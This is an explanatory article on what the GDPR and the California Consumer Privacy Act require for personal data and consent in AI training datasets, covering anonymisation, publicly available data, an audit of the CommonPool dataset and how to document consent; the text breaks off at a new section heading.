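# Consent and personal data in AI training datasets: what the GDPR and the California Consumer Privacy Act require

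## The two laws and whom they bind

A training dataset is a collection of text, images, records or other examples that developers use to build or adjust a machine-learning model. Many of these datasets contain information about people, such as names and photographs from the web, customers' messages, and patients' diagnoses. Two privacy laws shape much of what developers may do with this information: the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). Both are older than the current generation of AI models, and regulators are still working out how to apply them to training.

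The GDPR took effect in May 2018. California's governor signed the CCPA a month later, and it took effect on 1 January 2020. In November 2020, the state's voters passed the California Privacy Rights Act, which amended the CCPA, so "CCPA" now means the amended law. The act also created an enforcement body, the California Privacy Protection Agency, which adopted the nickname CalPrivacy in September 2025 (Francis and Gluck, 2025, *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*).

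### How personal data enters a training dataset

The largest datasets come from web scraping, the automated copying of content from websites. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, divides scraping into four steps in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The developer chooses sources and criteria, extracts the pages, removes duplicates and stray code, then structures and stores the rest. A scrape can be targeted, keeping to a list of sites, a language or a topic, or untargeted, following every link it finds. After an untargeted scrape, the developer may have little idea whose data it holds.

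Some developers use datasets that someone else has already scraped. A company that runs a chatbot or a photo service can train on its users' messages and pictures. Developers also buy or license collections from data brokers, publishers and image libraries. Volunteers record their voices or write sample answers, sometimes for pay. Hospitals and research groups supply records that they originally made to treat patients or run studies.

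The routes differ most in what the person knew. A volunteer dealt with the collector and could ask questions, whereas someone whose blog post was copied by a crawler will usually never hear of it. Getting the data second-hand does not by itself exempt a developer from either law. The GDPR governs "processing", which includes collection, storage, retrieval and nearly anything else done with data. The CCPA defines "collects" to include buying, renting, receiving or accessing personal information.

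### Opposite defaults

The GDPR prohibits any use of personal data without a legal basis. Article 6 lists six: the person's consent, a contract with that person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, and legitimate interests. The last allows a use of data that is necessary for a legitimate interest, unless the person's own interests or rights override that interest. The EDPB notes that private firms often rely on this basis when they scrape data for AI training. A developer that has another valid basis therefore does not need consent.

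The CCPA has no such list. A business must tell people, at or before collection, which categories of information it collects and why. It must keep to purposes that people would reasonably expect, or to other disclosed purposes compatible with the context of collection, and collect no more than is reasonably necessary and proportionate. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) set out these limits and give the example of a flashlight app, which users would not expect to collect their location. A business that stays within these limits does not need to ask for consent, though people can tell it to stop selling their information.

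California requires consent mainly when a purpose fails those tests, and in a few special cases such as selling the data of children under 16. The two laws define consent in nearly the same words, so a single well-drafted consent form might satisfy both, but they differ on when a developer needs consent.

The CCPA's rules on selling data are opt-out, but its purpose limits apply whether or not anyone objects, so the common label "opt-out law" overstates its contrast with the GDPR. For scraped data, the more important difference is probably that the CCPA excludes "publicly available" information from its definition of personal information, while the GDPR has no equivalent exclusion.

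### Who must comply with the GDPR

Under Article 3, the GDPR applies in two main cases, whatever the citizenship of the people whose data is used. First, it covers any organisation with an establishment in the EU that uses personal data in the context of that establishment's activities, wherever the computers are. A Paris lab that uses servers in Texas to train a model on personal data is covered, even if every person in the dataset is American. Second, it covers organisations with no EU establishment when they use data about people who are in the EU, if the use relates to offering those people goods or services or to monitoring their behaviour there.

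If a lab outside the EU with no EU customers scrapes forum posts by people in Spain, the GDPR binds it only if the scraping counts as monitoring their behaviour. Repeatedly tracking identified people would count, but copying a page once for its text is less likely to.

The GDPR applies to organizations of any size, whether or not they seek a profit, so it covers charities, universities and two-person start-ups. It exempts individuals who act for purely personal or household reasons, such as someone who fine-tunes a model on family photographs at home. The exemption would not apply to publishing those photographs as an open dataset. In its 2003 *Lindqvist* judgment, on the law that preceded the GDPR, the EU's Court of Justice held that the household exemption does not cover putting personal data on the internet for an unlimited audience.

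### Who must comply with the CCPA

The CCPA protects "consumers", meaning California residents, including those who are temporarily out of the state. The word misleads slightly, since it also covers employees and job applicants. The law's main duties fall only on a "business", a term defined in section 1798.140 of the state's Civil Code, which AGORA's *California AB 1170, SEC. 27-28 (CCPA Amendment 2025)* (2025) reproduces. A business is a for-profit entity that does business in California, collects consumers' personal information or has others collect it, and decides why and how to use that information. It must also meet at least one of these thresholds:

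- its gross revenue in the previous calendar year exceeded $26.625 million;
- in the course of a year it buys, sells or shares personal information about at least 100,000 consumers or households;
- it earns half or more of its annual revenue from selling or sharing consumers' personal information.

The statute's text still has the original revenue figure of $25 million, subject to adjustment. The current figure, which has applied since January 2025, comes from the *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* of the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy). The threshold is adjusted for inflation in January of every odd-numbered year, according to LegiScan's *CA AB3286*, and CalPrivacy must post the new amount by 15 January, under the provision that CounselStack reproduces. Anyone checking a company against the threshold in 2027 will need the new figure. CalPrivacy's checklist, *Does My Business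 Need To Comply With The CCPA?*, gives the old $25 million, so it is not a reliable source for the threshold.

The 100,000-consumer threshold leaves out collection, a gap that matters for AI. It counts only people whose information a company "buys, sells, or shares", and "shares" here means disclosing information for advertising that follows people from one site or app to another. A start-up with $5 million in revenue that scrapes a million Californians' profiles and keeps them to itself is therefore not a business under the statute's wording. It would be one if it had bought the same profiles and they counted as personal information.

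The regulations class government bodies and many nonprofits as "nonbusinesses", so public universities such as the University of California fall outside the CCPA's main duties. The GDPR makes no such exception, a difference that the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, highlights in *Does the CCPA as modified by the CPRA apply to your business?* A nonprofit can still come within the CCPA if a covered business controls it, shares its branding with it and passes consumers' information to it. A university that obtains personal information from a business may also take on duties by contract. A company that works for a university is not exempt just because the university is, since CalPrivacy's regulations make the company's duties depend on whether it is itself a business. Separate exemptions cover some data that other statutes, including the federal health-privacy law HIPAA,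 already govern.

### A lab hires a scraping firm

Both laws divide responsibility according to who makes the decisions. Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The European Data Protection Board considers three versions of an arrangement in which an AI lab pays another firm to scrape the web for it.

If the lab gives documented instructions, in particular about which sources and categories of data to collect, the lab will generally be the controller and the scraping firm may be its processor. If the two companies decide together to develop a model and jointly set the collection criteria, they are joint controllers, even if one only scrapes and the other only trains. If the firm had already built the dataset for its own purposes before the lab became involved, each is a separate controller for its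 own part. In principle, the firm is not responsible for what the lab then does with the data, but the lab remains responsible for its own use of the data even though the firm collected it.

Whether a firm is a controller or a processor under the GDPR depends on what it actually does. Article 28 requires a contract between the two, but a firm that chooses the purposes of the processing is a controller even if the contract calls it a "processor". A scraping firm that collects data for one lab, keeps a copy and sells it to a second lab becomes a controller for that sale. Article 26 requires joint controllers to have an arrangement that divides their duties, but a person in the dataset may still exercise their rights against any of them.

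California's counterpart to the processor is the service provider, and there the contract counts for much more. The California Privacy Protection Agency requires it to name the specific purposes of the work, to forbid the service provider to sell the information and, with some exceptions, to forbid combining it with information from elsewhere. Without a compliant contract the firm is not a service provider at all, and a business that hands it personal information may be making a sale, which triggers people's right to opt out. (A "contractor" is a near twin of the service provider, which must also certify that it understands the restrictions.)

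The service provider may use the information internally to build or improve the services it provides to that business, even if the contract doesn't mention this. The scraping firm could therefore use the lab's data to improve its filters, but not to do work for a rival. If the lab never enforces its contract, it may lose the defence that it had no reason to suspect misuse.

### The principles of Article 5

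Having a legal basis is only the start of compliance with the GDPR. Article 5, part of which Eduverse's *Principles relating to processing of personal data* reproduces, sets out principles that apply to every use of personal data, whatever the basis:

- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: the controller needs a legal basis, must treat people fairly and must be open about what it does with their data.
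- Purpose limitation: it must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and not use it later for an incompatible one.
- Data minimisation: it may use only data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose.
- Accuracy: it must keep data correct and, where necessary, up to date.
- Storage limitation: it may keep data in a form that identifies people only as long as the purpose requires, with more latitude for archives, research and statistics.
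- Integrity and confidentiality: it must protect data against unauthorised use, loss and damage.
- Accountability: it must comply with all of these and be able to demonstrate that it does.

Accountability is a serious problem for scraped datasets. The EDPB concedes that neither the scraper nor a later recipient may be able to tell exactly whose data a dataset contains. It also concedes that it is "not obvious" how to meet the accountability principle in that case, but still requires controllers to do so.

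### Which texts bind

An EU regulation such as the GDPR is a statute that applies directly in every member state, while a California regulation is a rule that an agency writes under a statute. Both are binding, and a breach of CalPrivacy's regulations counts as a violation of the CCPA. Courts settle what the statutes mean, and national courts and authorities in the EU must follow the Court of Justice's interpretation of the GDPR.

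Guidance carries less weight than the law itself. Final EDPB guidelines and opinions, such as Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, show how the authorities read the law. A developer that ignores them is taking a risk, but a court can disagree with them. Draft guidelines carry less weight than final ones. The EDPB's scraping guidelines, the most detailed European text on the subject, are a draft, which the board adopted for public consultation on 7 July 2026. They are good evidence of what regulators currently think, but they don't reliably predict the final wording. CalPrivacy's FAQs carry even less weight, and the agency says they are not legal advice or regulatory guidance.

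Proposed rules can change before they are adopted. The draft that CalPrivacy published in November 2024 defined "artificial intelligence" and, in the part on risk assessments, referred to the operation of generative models. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that both were removed before the board adopted the rules in July 2025. Anyone who had built a compliance programme on the draft would have had to redo part of it. The agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), which is still pending, would amend the rules on browser signals that opt people out of the sale of their data.

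The largest pending change is the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other EU digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Its AI part, which delayed deadlines in the EU's AI Act, has been in force since July 2026, but its data part is not law. The member states' governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position would amend the GDPR to say that developers may rely on legitimate interests for AI training, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments would also keep the current definition of personal data. KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027. The GDPR remains unchanged until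 the Parliament and the governments agree on a text.

Each EU country has its own data protection authority to enforce the GDPR, and people can also go to court themselves. In California, both CalPrivacy and the state attorney general enforce the CCPA, and BakerHostetler's *California Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes the two as increasingly active. Individual Californians can sue under the CCPA only over certain data breaches.

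| | GDPR | CCPA |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Anyone whose data an EU-established organisation uses in the context of its EU activities; people in the EU whom a foreign organisation targets or monitors | California residents, including employees and job applicants |
| Who is bound | Controllers and processors of any size, including nonprofits and public bodies; not individuals acting for purely personal or household reasons | For-profit businesses that meet a threshold, and some entities they control; service providers, contractors and other recipients have separate duties |
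| Default rule | No use of personal data without one of six legal bases | Use permitted, subject to notice, limits on purpose and rights to opt out; consent needed for purposes outside those limits |
| Enforcer | National data protection authorities and courts | CalPrivacy and the state attorney general; individuals only after certain data breaches |

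## Deciding whether a dataset contains personal data

Neither law covers every dataset that began with information about people. Under Article 4 of the GDPR, personal data means any information about a living human being whose identity is known or could be worked out. Anything else is anonymous, and the GDPR lets developers train on it, sell it or post it online, which gives them an incentive to call their data anonymous.

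Under the definition, information is personal data if it relates to a person and someone could identify that person. Otherwise, it is anonymous.

### Does the information relate to a person?

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the fullest recent guidance, explain that information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. A medical record or a photograph relates to someone by its content. The value of a house relates to the owner by its purpose if a tax office uses it to calculate the owner's bill. Location data that a company collects from its taxis to plan better routes relates to the drivers by its effect, because it also shows when each driver takes a break.

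Much of the text in training datasets expresses people's opinions. In a 2025 judgment discussed below, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that a personal opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who expressed it. A restaurant review therefore relates to the reviewer, as well as to any waiter it describes.

A general statement, such as the EDPB's example "Green is a popular colour", does not relate to any particular person. Someone might guess from it that a man called Connor likes green. That guess would be personal data about Connor, but the original statement would still be anonymous.

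### Could someone identify that person?

Under the EDPB's definition, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that they can be treated differently. This doesn't require a name. On a street where many people wear black suits and many are walking dogs, "the person in a black suit who is walking a dog" may describe only one person. An advertising company that recognises a browser from its settings and follows it from site to site has identified the user, even if it never learns who they are. Deleting the names from a set of chat logs is therefore not enough to prevent identification, because a user's job, home town and illness may together fit only one person.

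Recital 26 of the GDPR limits the test to means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use, because an investigator with unlimited resources could trace almost any data to someone. For data not to count as personal, the chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, though it needn't be zero. The CJEU's case law lets a data holder disregard a method that is impossible, illegal, or would take disproportionate time, money or labour.

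The EDPB reads these exceptions narrowly. A company that lacks the skill to re-identify people may be able to hire a specialist, so its own lack of skill does little to show that re-identification is unlikely. A legal ban matters only where people are likely to obey it, and criminal hackers probably won't. A contract that forbids re-identification offers even less assurance, because the parties can revise or ignore it. The EDPB is also wary of arguments that nobody would have a motive to re-identify people.

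Whether a dataset contains personal data can change over time. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of re-identification, partly because they can gather scattered public information quickly. If the risk of re-identification is no longer insignificant, anonymous data becomes personal again, and the GDPR applies to whatever the holder does with it from then on.

### EDPS v SRB: personal for one holder, anonymous for another

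Many datasets are pseudonymised, meaning that the holder replaces names and other direct identifiers with codes and keeps the key separately. The data is still personal data for anyone with the key. Until recently, lawyers disagreed about whether it was also personal data for a recipient without the key.

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), usually known as *EDPS v SRB*, arose from the 2017 failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on a preliminary decision about compensation. It sent some of the comments, labelled with codes instead of names, to the consultancy Deloitte, which was valuing the effects of the bank's resolution. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European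 Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, agreed with them. The SRB argued that Deloitte had received only anonymous data.

The CJEU held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. If pseudonymisation effectively prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may be anonymous for that recipient while remaining personal for the sender.

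The SRB still lost on the duty to inform. The CJEU assessed that duty from the SRB's position at the time of collection, because the duty concerns the relationship between the person and the organisation that collects the data. The SRB therefore had to tell people about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The CJEU set aside the lower court's ruling in the SRB's favour and sent the case back.

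The dispute fell under a separate regulation that governs EU institutions. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that the ruling also applies to the GDPR, because the CJEU described the two regulations' definitions of personal data as essentially identical.

If a hospital sends coded patient records to an independent research institute, keeps the key and never takes the records back, the EDPB would assess the institute's copy from the institute's perspective, so that copy may be anonymous. The hospital must still treat its own copy as personal data.

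The result changes if the institute works on the hospital's instructions. The institute is then a processor, and the EDPB judges whether the data is personal from the hospital's perspective for both of them. An AI lab therefore cannot take customer records outside the GDPR by sending coded copies to a contractor for labelling.

If a recipient is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who can identify the people in it, the data is personal for that third party and, indirectly, for the recipient too. A developer that publishes a dataset makes it available to everyone, including investigative journalists and data brokers with large files of their own. *EDPS v SRB* is therefore useful mainly for controlled transfers between organisations, and probably offers little to anyone planning an open release.

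### The draft guidelines on anonymisation

The new guidelines will replace Opinion 05/2014 once they are final, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, wrote that opinion before the GDPR existed. Controllers that used it to assess a dataset before the new guidelines came out need not repeat the assessment, though the EDPB recommends checking the risk periodically.

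The draft keeps the opinion's three-part structure but reworks the criteria. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) sets out all three:

- No Record Isolation: the data contains no unique combination of attributes that relates to a single individual.
- No Linkage: nobody can link a record to one in another dataset that relates, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same individual.
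- No Inference: nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference about an individual from the data.

A "record" here means everything in the dataset known to concern the same person, even if it is spread over many rows or photographs. Long records are the hardest to anonymise because each added detail makes the combination more likely to be unique.

Averages and totals can fail the inference test too. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes its engineers' total pay, €550,000. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that five of them, who make up one team, earn €480,000 between them. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

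An inference is "specific" if it concerns one identifiable person. It is "meaningful" if it could affect that person's rights or interests and depends on the dataset rather than on general knowledge. Suppose someone uses an anonymised dataset to infer that a certain man has diabetes. To test whether the inference depends on the dataset, the EDPB suggests that the controller remove his record from the original data, anonymise the data again and repeat the inference. If it works just as well without his record, it came from patterns in the wider population and the dataset passes. If it works only when his record is included, the dataset contains information about him. The same reasoning applies to synthetic data, which software generates to resemble real records, and to trained models, whose own status is a separate question.

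A dataset that meets all three criteria is anonymous. A dataset that fails a criterion may still be anonymous, but the controller has to assess whether the failure would let someone identify a person.

Controllers can apply the criteria in two ways. Under the contextual approach, a controller examines what each likely holder of the data could do. This follows the legal standard exactly, but the controller can easily overlook someone's capabilities. Under the simplified approach, the controller ignores the differences between holders and checks whether anyone could re-identify people in the data. This is safer and often easier, but it leads controllers to treat some anonymous data as personal. A controller can also combine the two. For example, it might use the simplified approach and find that someone with certain extra medical information could re-identify patients, then use the contextual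 approach to check whether any recipient could realistically get that information.

Under the draft, anonymisation is itself a use of personal data, so a developer that scrapes profiles and then removes the identifiers needs a legal basis for doing so. The draft also states that if a dataset mixes personal and anonymous data, the GDPR applies to all of it unless the developer handles the parts separately. For example, the GDPR would apply to a whole dataset of a billion otherwise anonymous images if one image of a legible passport were kept among them.

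### Objections to the draft

The EDPB consulted 115 participants from industry, campaign groups, universities, law firms and public bodies at an event in December 2025, before it wrote the draft (Inside Privacy, *EDPB Publishes Report on Stakeholder Event on Anonymisation and Pseudonymisation*, 2026).

The law firm Stephenson Harwood considers the draft stricter than many organisations' current practice in its treatment of processors, legal prohibitions and contracts, and expects some companies to have to revisit existing data flows. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog of the law firm Covington, calls the rule on processors "striking" because *EDPS v SRB* itself concerned data sent to a processor. The CJEU could not take that fact into account. If it had, and had followed the EDPB's reasoning, the comments would have been personal data for Deloitte simply because they were personal data for the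 SRB.

Civil-society groups have objected from the other side, though mainly to the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's proposal to write its own reading of the ruling into the GDPR's definition of personal data. The privacy group noyb argued that the ruling depended on its particular facts and left "very little room" to exempt pseudonyms. With two other groups, EDRi and ICCL, it warned of a "blank check" for AI companies. *Context Is Not a Loophole* (2026), the essay that reports these positions, argues against them that too broad a definition can itself harm privacy, because companies will keep the identifiable version of their data if anonymising it brings no legal benefit.

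The essay seems right that the CJEU stated a general principle, which the EDPB has now adopted. The groups' concern is still partly valid in practice, because people whose coded data has gone to another company can rarely check what that company could do with it. The EDPB opposed the Commission's new definition. The Omnibus negotiations also cover a proposed Article 25a on pseudonymised data.

The consultation on the guidelines closed on 30 October 2026, and no final version appears to have come out by early December.

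### Deidentified data in California

The CCPA's nearest equivalent to anonymous data is "deidentified" information. Under section 1798.140 of the Civil Code, this is information that nobody could reasonably use to infer something about a particular consumer or otherwise link to one. The business that holds it must also meet three conditions:

- it takes reasonable measures to ensure that nobody can associate the information with a consumer or household;
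- it publicly commits to keep the information in deidentified form and not to try to re-identify it, except to test its own deidentification;
- it binds every recipient by contract to follow the same rules.

The GDPR test depends only on whether identification is realistically possible, while California's also depends on the holder's conduct. A dataset that cannot be traced to anyone could still fail the California test because its holder never made the public commitment. An open download under an ordinary Creative Commons licence would probably fail the third condition, since such licences contain no promise not to re-identify people. Deidentified patient data is subject to additional rules.

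Changing a dataset's file format doesn't change whether it contains personal information. AB 1008, a 2024 amendment to the California Consumer Privacy Act, confirmed that personal information can exist in compressed or encrypted files and in AI systems capable of outputting it (Francis, Do and Gray, *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*).

### One public post under two laws

California's larger exclusion covers "publicly available" information, even if it easily identifies someone. Section 1798.140 lists three kinds: lawfully available government records; information that a business has a reasonable basis to believe was lawfully made available to the general public by the consumer or by widely distributed media; and information from someone to whom the consumer disclosed it without restricting the audience.

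Suppose a nurse posts on a public social media account under her own name: "Third night shift in a row, and this hospital still can't find enough staff." A company with offices in Dublin and San Francisco, large enough for the CCPA to cover it, scrapes the post to train a language model.

If the nurse lives in Cork and the Dublin office runs the project, the post is personal data. It expresses her opinion, her name identifies her, and the GDPR has no exclusion for things that people publish. The company needs a legal basis before it copies the post, and it must also meet the GDPR's other duties.

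If the woman who wrote the post lives in Fresno and the company's San Francisco office runs the project, the company will say that she made the post available to the general public. If the company reasonably believes this, the post isn't personal information, and the CCPA's rules on notice, purpose, deletion and sale do not apply to it.

Small changes to the facts could bring the post back under the CCPA:

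- She shared it only with friends, and one of them copied it to a public forum.
- It came from a hacked database, so nobody made it available lawfully.
- It included a selfie, from which the company extracted a faceprint to recognise her. Biometric information that a business collects without the consumer's knowledge is never "publicly available".
- The company used the post to infer her political views. California treats inferences about a consumer as personal information, and the company's own inference is not something she published.

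Scholars disagree about how far the exclusion covers mass scraping. Francis and colleagues observe that training data often comes from publicly available information that US privacy laws exempt. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) argues that an indiscriminate scraper cannot have a "reasonable basis" for its belief, because it never considers who posted something or for whom. The paper also suggests that public information may lose its exemption if a business uses it for a different purpose, but the current definition contains no such condition.

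Their main argument is stronger for some sources than for others. A company has a fairly good case that its belief is reasonable if it scrapes only public accounts on a platform with clear privacy settings, but a much weaker one if it scrapes image-hosting sites, where strangers repost each other's files. The statute doesn't specify how much checking a reasonable basis requires. Hong and colleagues want legislatures to expressly exclude indiscriminately scraped data, which suggests that the current wording doesn't settle whether such data is excluded.

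### What an audit of CommonPool found

Hong and colleagues had in mind DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images from web pages that the nonprofit Common Crawl archived between 2014 and 2022. Its curators released it in 2023 as a table of links and captions, with a script that downloads the images. They warned that the dataset very probably contained sensitive data, and they set the script to blur faces by default.

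Nobody can look through 12.8 billion images, so in April 2025 the researchers downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million, or 0.1%. About a fifth of the links no longer worked. They ran text-recognition software on the images, searched the text and captions for keywords, and used Microsoft's Presidio tool to flag possible personal details. Presidio often flagged random digits as identity numbers, so the researchers inspected the flagged items by hand.

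They found credit cards with names and security codes, driver's licences, US social security numbers, birth certificates and passports, including one belonging to a child. Some photographs still carried the exact coordinates where they were taken.

For résumés, the researchers also estimated a total. A keyword search found 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 showed legible résumés or cover letters that were not obviously fake. The researchers confirmed that the person existed in 168 cases by finding an online profile or news item that shared at least three details with the document. They scaled this count up a thousandfold and, allowing for sampling error, estimated that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such images. The true number of résumés is probably much higher, because many real people have no public profile to match.

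The paper gives no total for identity documents. The claim that CommonPool probably contains "millions" of passports, credit cards and similar documents comes from press coverage reposted in beSpacific's *Major AI training data set contains millions of examples of personal data*. Presidio flagged about 4,100 captions in the sample as containing government ID numbers. Multiplying that by a thousand would give a figure in the millions, but many of Presidio's detections were false.

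To test the blurring, the researchers ran a second face detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. It found faces in about 19,000. The curators' tool had found at least one face in roughly 92% of these, but none in the other 1,445. The researchers checked those 1,445 by hand and found that 854 showed real people, while the rest were drawings or false alarms. Scaled up to the full dataset, the missed images of real people come to between 100 million and 119 million images with unblurred human faces. This is a low estimate because it omits faces that both tools missed and pictures in which the curators' tool blurred only some of the faces.

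Most of the missed faces were under 400 square pixels and would be hard to recognise on their own. But 52 of the 854 images came with a name, 155 with a location, and 48 showed young children. A caption can also identify someone whose face is blurred. Users can switch the blurring off, and the release includes the coordinates of every detected face, which makes the faces easier to extract.

Under the GDPR, CommonPool as a whole therefore contains personal data. Under California law, some of its contents may be "publicly available", but a business would struggle to argue that a leaked credit card qualifies.

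### Estimating from a sample

Anyone checking a large dataset can use the same method. Suppose a developer checks 1 million records chosen at random from a dataset of 1 billion and finds 12 identity documents. The sample is a thousandth of the dataset, so the best estimate of the total number of identity documents is 12 × 1,000 = 12,000.

Another sample of the same size might easily have contained 9 documents, or 16. Counts of rare items like these closely follow a Poisson distribution. For a count of 12, the standard 95% interval for the average number per sample runs from 6.2 to 21.0. If the true average were 6.2, a sample would contain 12 or more documents only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 21.0, 12 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Multiplying by 1,000 gives a total of about 6,200 to 21,000 documents.

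This interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the checking process catches 80% of the sampled documents that contain personal data, the developer should divide by 0.8, which raises the estimate to 15,000 and the interval to about 7,800 to 26,000.

Now suppose the sample contains no identity documents. If a fraction *p* of all records were identity documents, the chance of missing every one in a million draws would be (1 − *p*)^1,000,000. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3 in a million, so at the 95% confidence level, the full dataset could still contain up to about 3,000 identity documents.

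A larger sample lowers that ceiling only slowly. If the developer checks 10 million records and finds no personal data, the ceiling is still about 300. To have a 95% chance of finding a single passport among a billion records, the developer would have to check 950 million of them.

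## Establishing what people agreed to

People who consented to being in a dataset may not have agreed to what a developer wants to do with it. Someone who lets a university record her voice for a study of regional accents has not agreed that a company may build a voice-cloning product from the recording. Curators often state that everyone in a dataset consented, but a developer still has to check whether the consent was valid and then compare its wording with each planned use.

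### What makes consent valid

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, the controller must be able to prove that the person consented, and the person may withdraw consent at any time.

California's definition of consent, in section 1798.140(h) of the Civil Code, is nearly identical to the GDPR's but adds that the agreement must be for "a narrowly defined particular purpose". According to the copy published by the compliance firm Prighter, a person does not consent by accepting broad terms of use that mix data practices with unrelated matters, by closing or hovering over a piece of content, or by agreeing through a "dark pattern", an interface that substantially impairs the user's choice.

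Under the GDPR, consent is freely given only if people can refuse without being punished for it. A chatbot company has to process a user's question to answer it, but it doesn't have to train its next model on the question. If it turns away everyone who refuses training, Article 7(4) makes the consent of those who agree doubtful. Employees may also feel unable to refuse when a manager asks for their call recordings. In an example from the California Privacy Protection Agency, an app needs the user's location to find cheap petrol nearby, but its developer may not make users agree to the sale of that location to data brokers as part of the same choice.

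For consent to be specific, a request has to separate its purposes so that people can accept one and refuse another. "To improve our services" could mean fixing a bug or training a face recogniser. Developers of general-purpose models can't list everything a model will eventually do, but they can tell people which data they will use, what kind of model they will train and who will have access to it. Scientific researchers may describe their purposes somewhat more broadly.

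For consent to be informed, people must know at least who the controller is and what it intends to do with their data. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent add that the request should name any other controllers that want to rely on the same consent. Even a careful consent process can fail to mention AI development. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) examined Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of homes and families around the world. Its documentation explains how the project obtained consent, but does not list AI development as a purpose or indicate that people agreed to the use of their biometric data.

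Unambiguous consent requires an action, and the CJEU held in *Planet49* (2019) that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked does not count. A setting that permits training until the user finds it and turns it off fails for the same reason, although the company may have another legal basis. California's regulations reject a banner that offers only "Accept All" and "More Information", because accepting takes one step and refusing takes several. *Avoiding Dark Patterns* (2024), an advisory from the CPPA (now known as CalPrivacy), stresses that a design's effect determines whether it is a dark pattern, whatever the designer intended. Under the regulations, a business that uses a dark pattern to get consent to sell data has not obtained consent.

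Old datasets are weakest on proof of consent. In *Orange Romania* (2020), the CJEU considered a telecoms company's contracts, which had a ticked box indicating that customers consented to copies of their identity cards. Sales staff might have ticked the box before the customer signed, so the signed contract did not prove consent. Anyone assembling a training dataset should therefore keep each version of the consent form and record who agreed to which version and when. A company that buys the dataset and wants to rely on the participants' consent needs those records too, because a seller's assurance that "all participants consented" is poor evidence without the form.

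### Five separate permissions

Suppose the university with the accent recordings wants to make as much use of them as it can. It needs to know whether each volunteer agreed to:

- collection, so that the university may record the voice and keep it for the accent study;
- training by the collector, so that the university may build a speech model from it;
- sharing with named parties, such as a particular laboratory abroad;
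- public release, so that anyone may download the recording;
- commercial reuse, so that someone may make money from it.

A volunteer who agrees to have her voice recorded for a linguistics study has not agreed to its use in training a speech model, because the purpose is different. A linguist measures her vowels and publishes an average, whereas a speech model might learn to imitate her. Even if she accepts that risk from the university, she has not accepted it from a foreign laboratory, which she may know nothing about and which may have weaker security. The university can hold a named laboratory to a contract, but if it releases the recordings publicly, it cannot control who receives them and may never learn who has downloaded them.

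Commercial reuse is also a separate permission. Some people will happily give their voice to science but object to a company profiting from it. Others might license a recording to one company for a fee but refuse to see it posted online. The five permissions therefore can't be ranked so that each includes the ones below it, and a curator should record each separately.

Using personal data without consent is not always unlawful, since neither law requires consent for every use. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) goes further than either law, advising on ethical grounds that developers find a different dataset if the original consent does not extend to their project. But once a controller has asked for consent, the EDPB's 2020 guidelines do not let it switch to legitimate interests if that consent turns out to be invalid. People who were told that the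 choice was theirs would have good reason to call the switch unfair.

### The consent questions in a datasheet

The most widely known tool for recording this information comes from Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*. Manufacturers of electronic components supply a datasheet with each part, giving its characteristics and recommended uses, and the paper proposes that curators do the same for datasets. For a dataset about people, its questions on collection include these, in shortened form:

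- Did the data come directly from the individuals, or from third parties such as websites?
- Did the collectors notify the individuals, and in what words?
- Did the individuals consent to the collection and use of their data, and what exact language did they agree to?
- Can they revoke their consent, either entirely or for certain uses?
- Has anyone analysed the dataset's potential impact on them?

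The request for the exact consent language is probably the most useful part. A later user can learn almost nothing from "Participants gave informed consent", but could check the form itself to see whether it mentioned training, other companies or publication.

The questions can serve as a checklist, although Gebru and colleagues did not intend them as one and worded them to discourage yes-or-no answers. The questions on distribution cover licences, restrictions imposed by third parties and export controls, but no question covers whether people agreed to redistribution. Someone checking a dataset should therefore also ask which of the planned releases the consent wording covers and which recipients it names.

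A completed datasheet does not settle whether a dataset is lawful. On the advice of lawyers, Gebru and colleagues replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones, so that curators would not have to make legal judgements. They also broke up a section on legal and ethical considerations because product teams tended to skip those questions when they were grouped together.

### How often curators answer them

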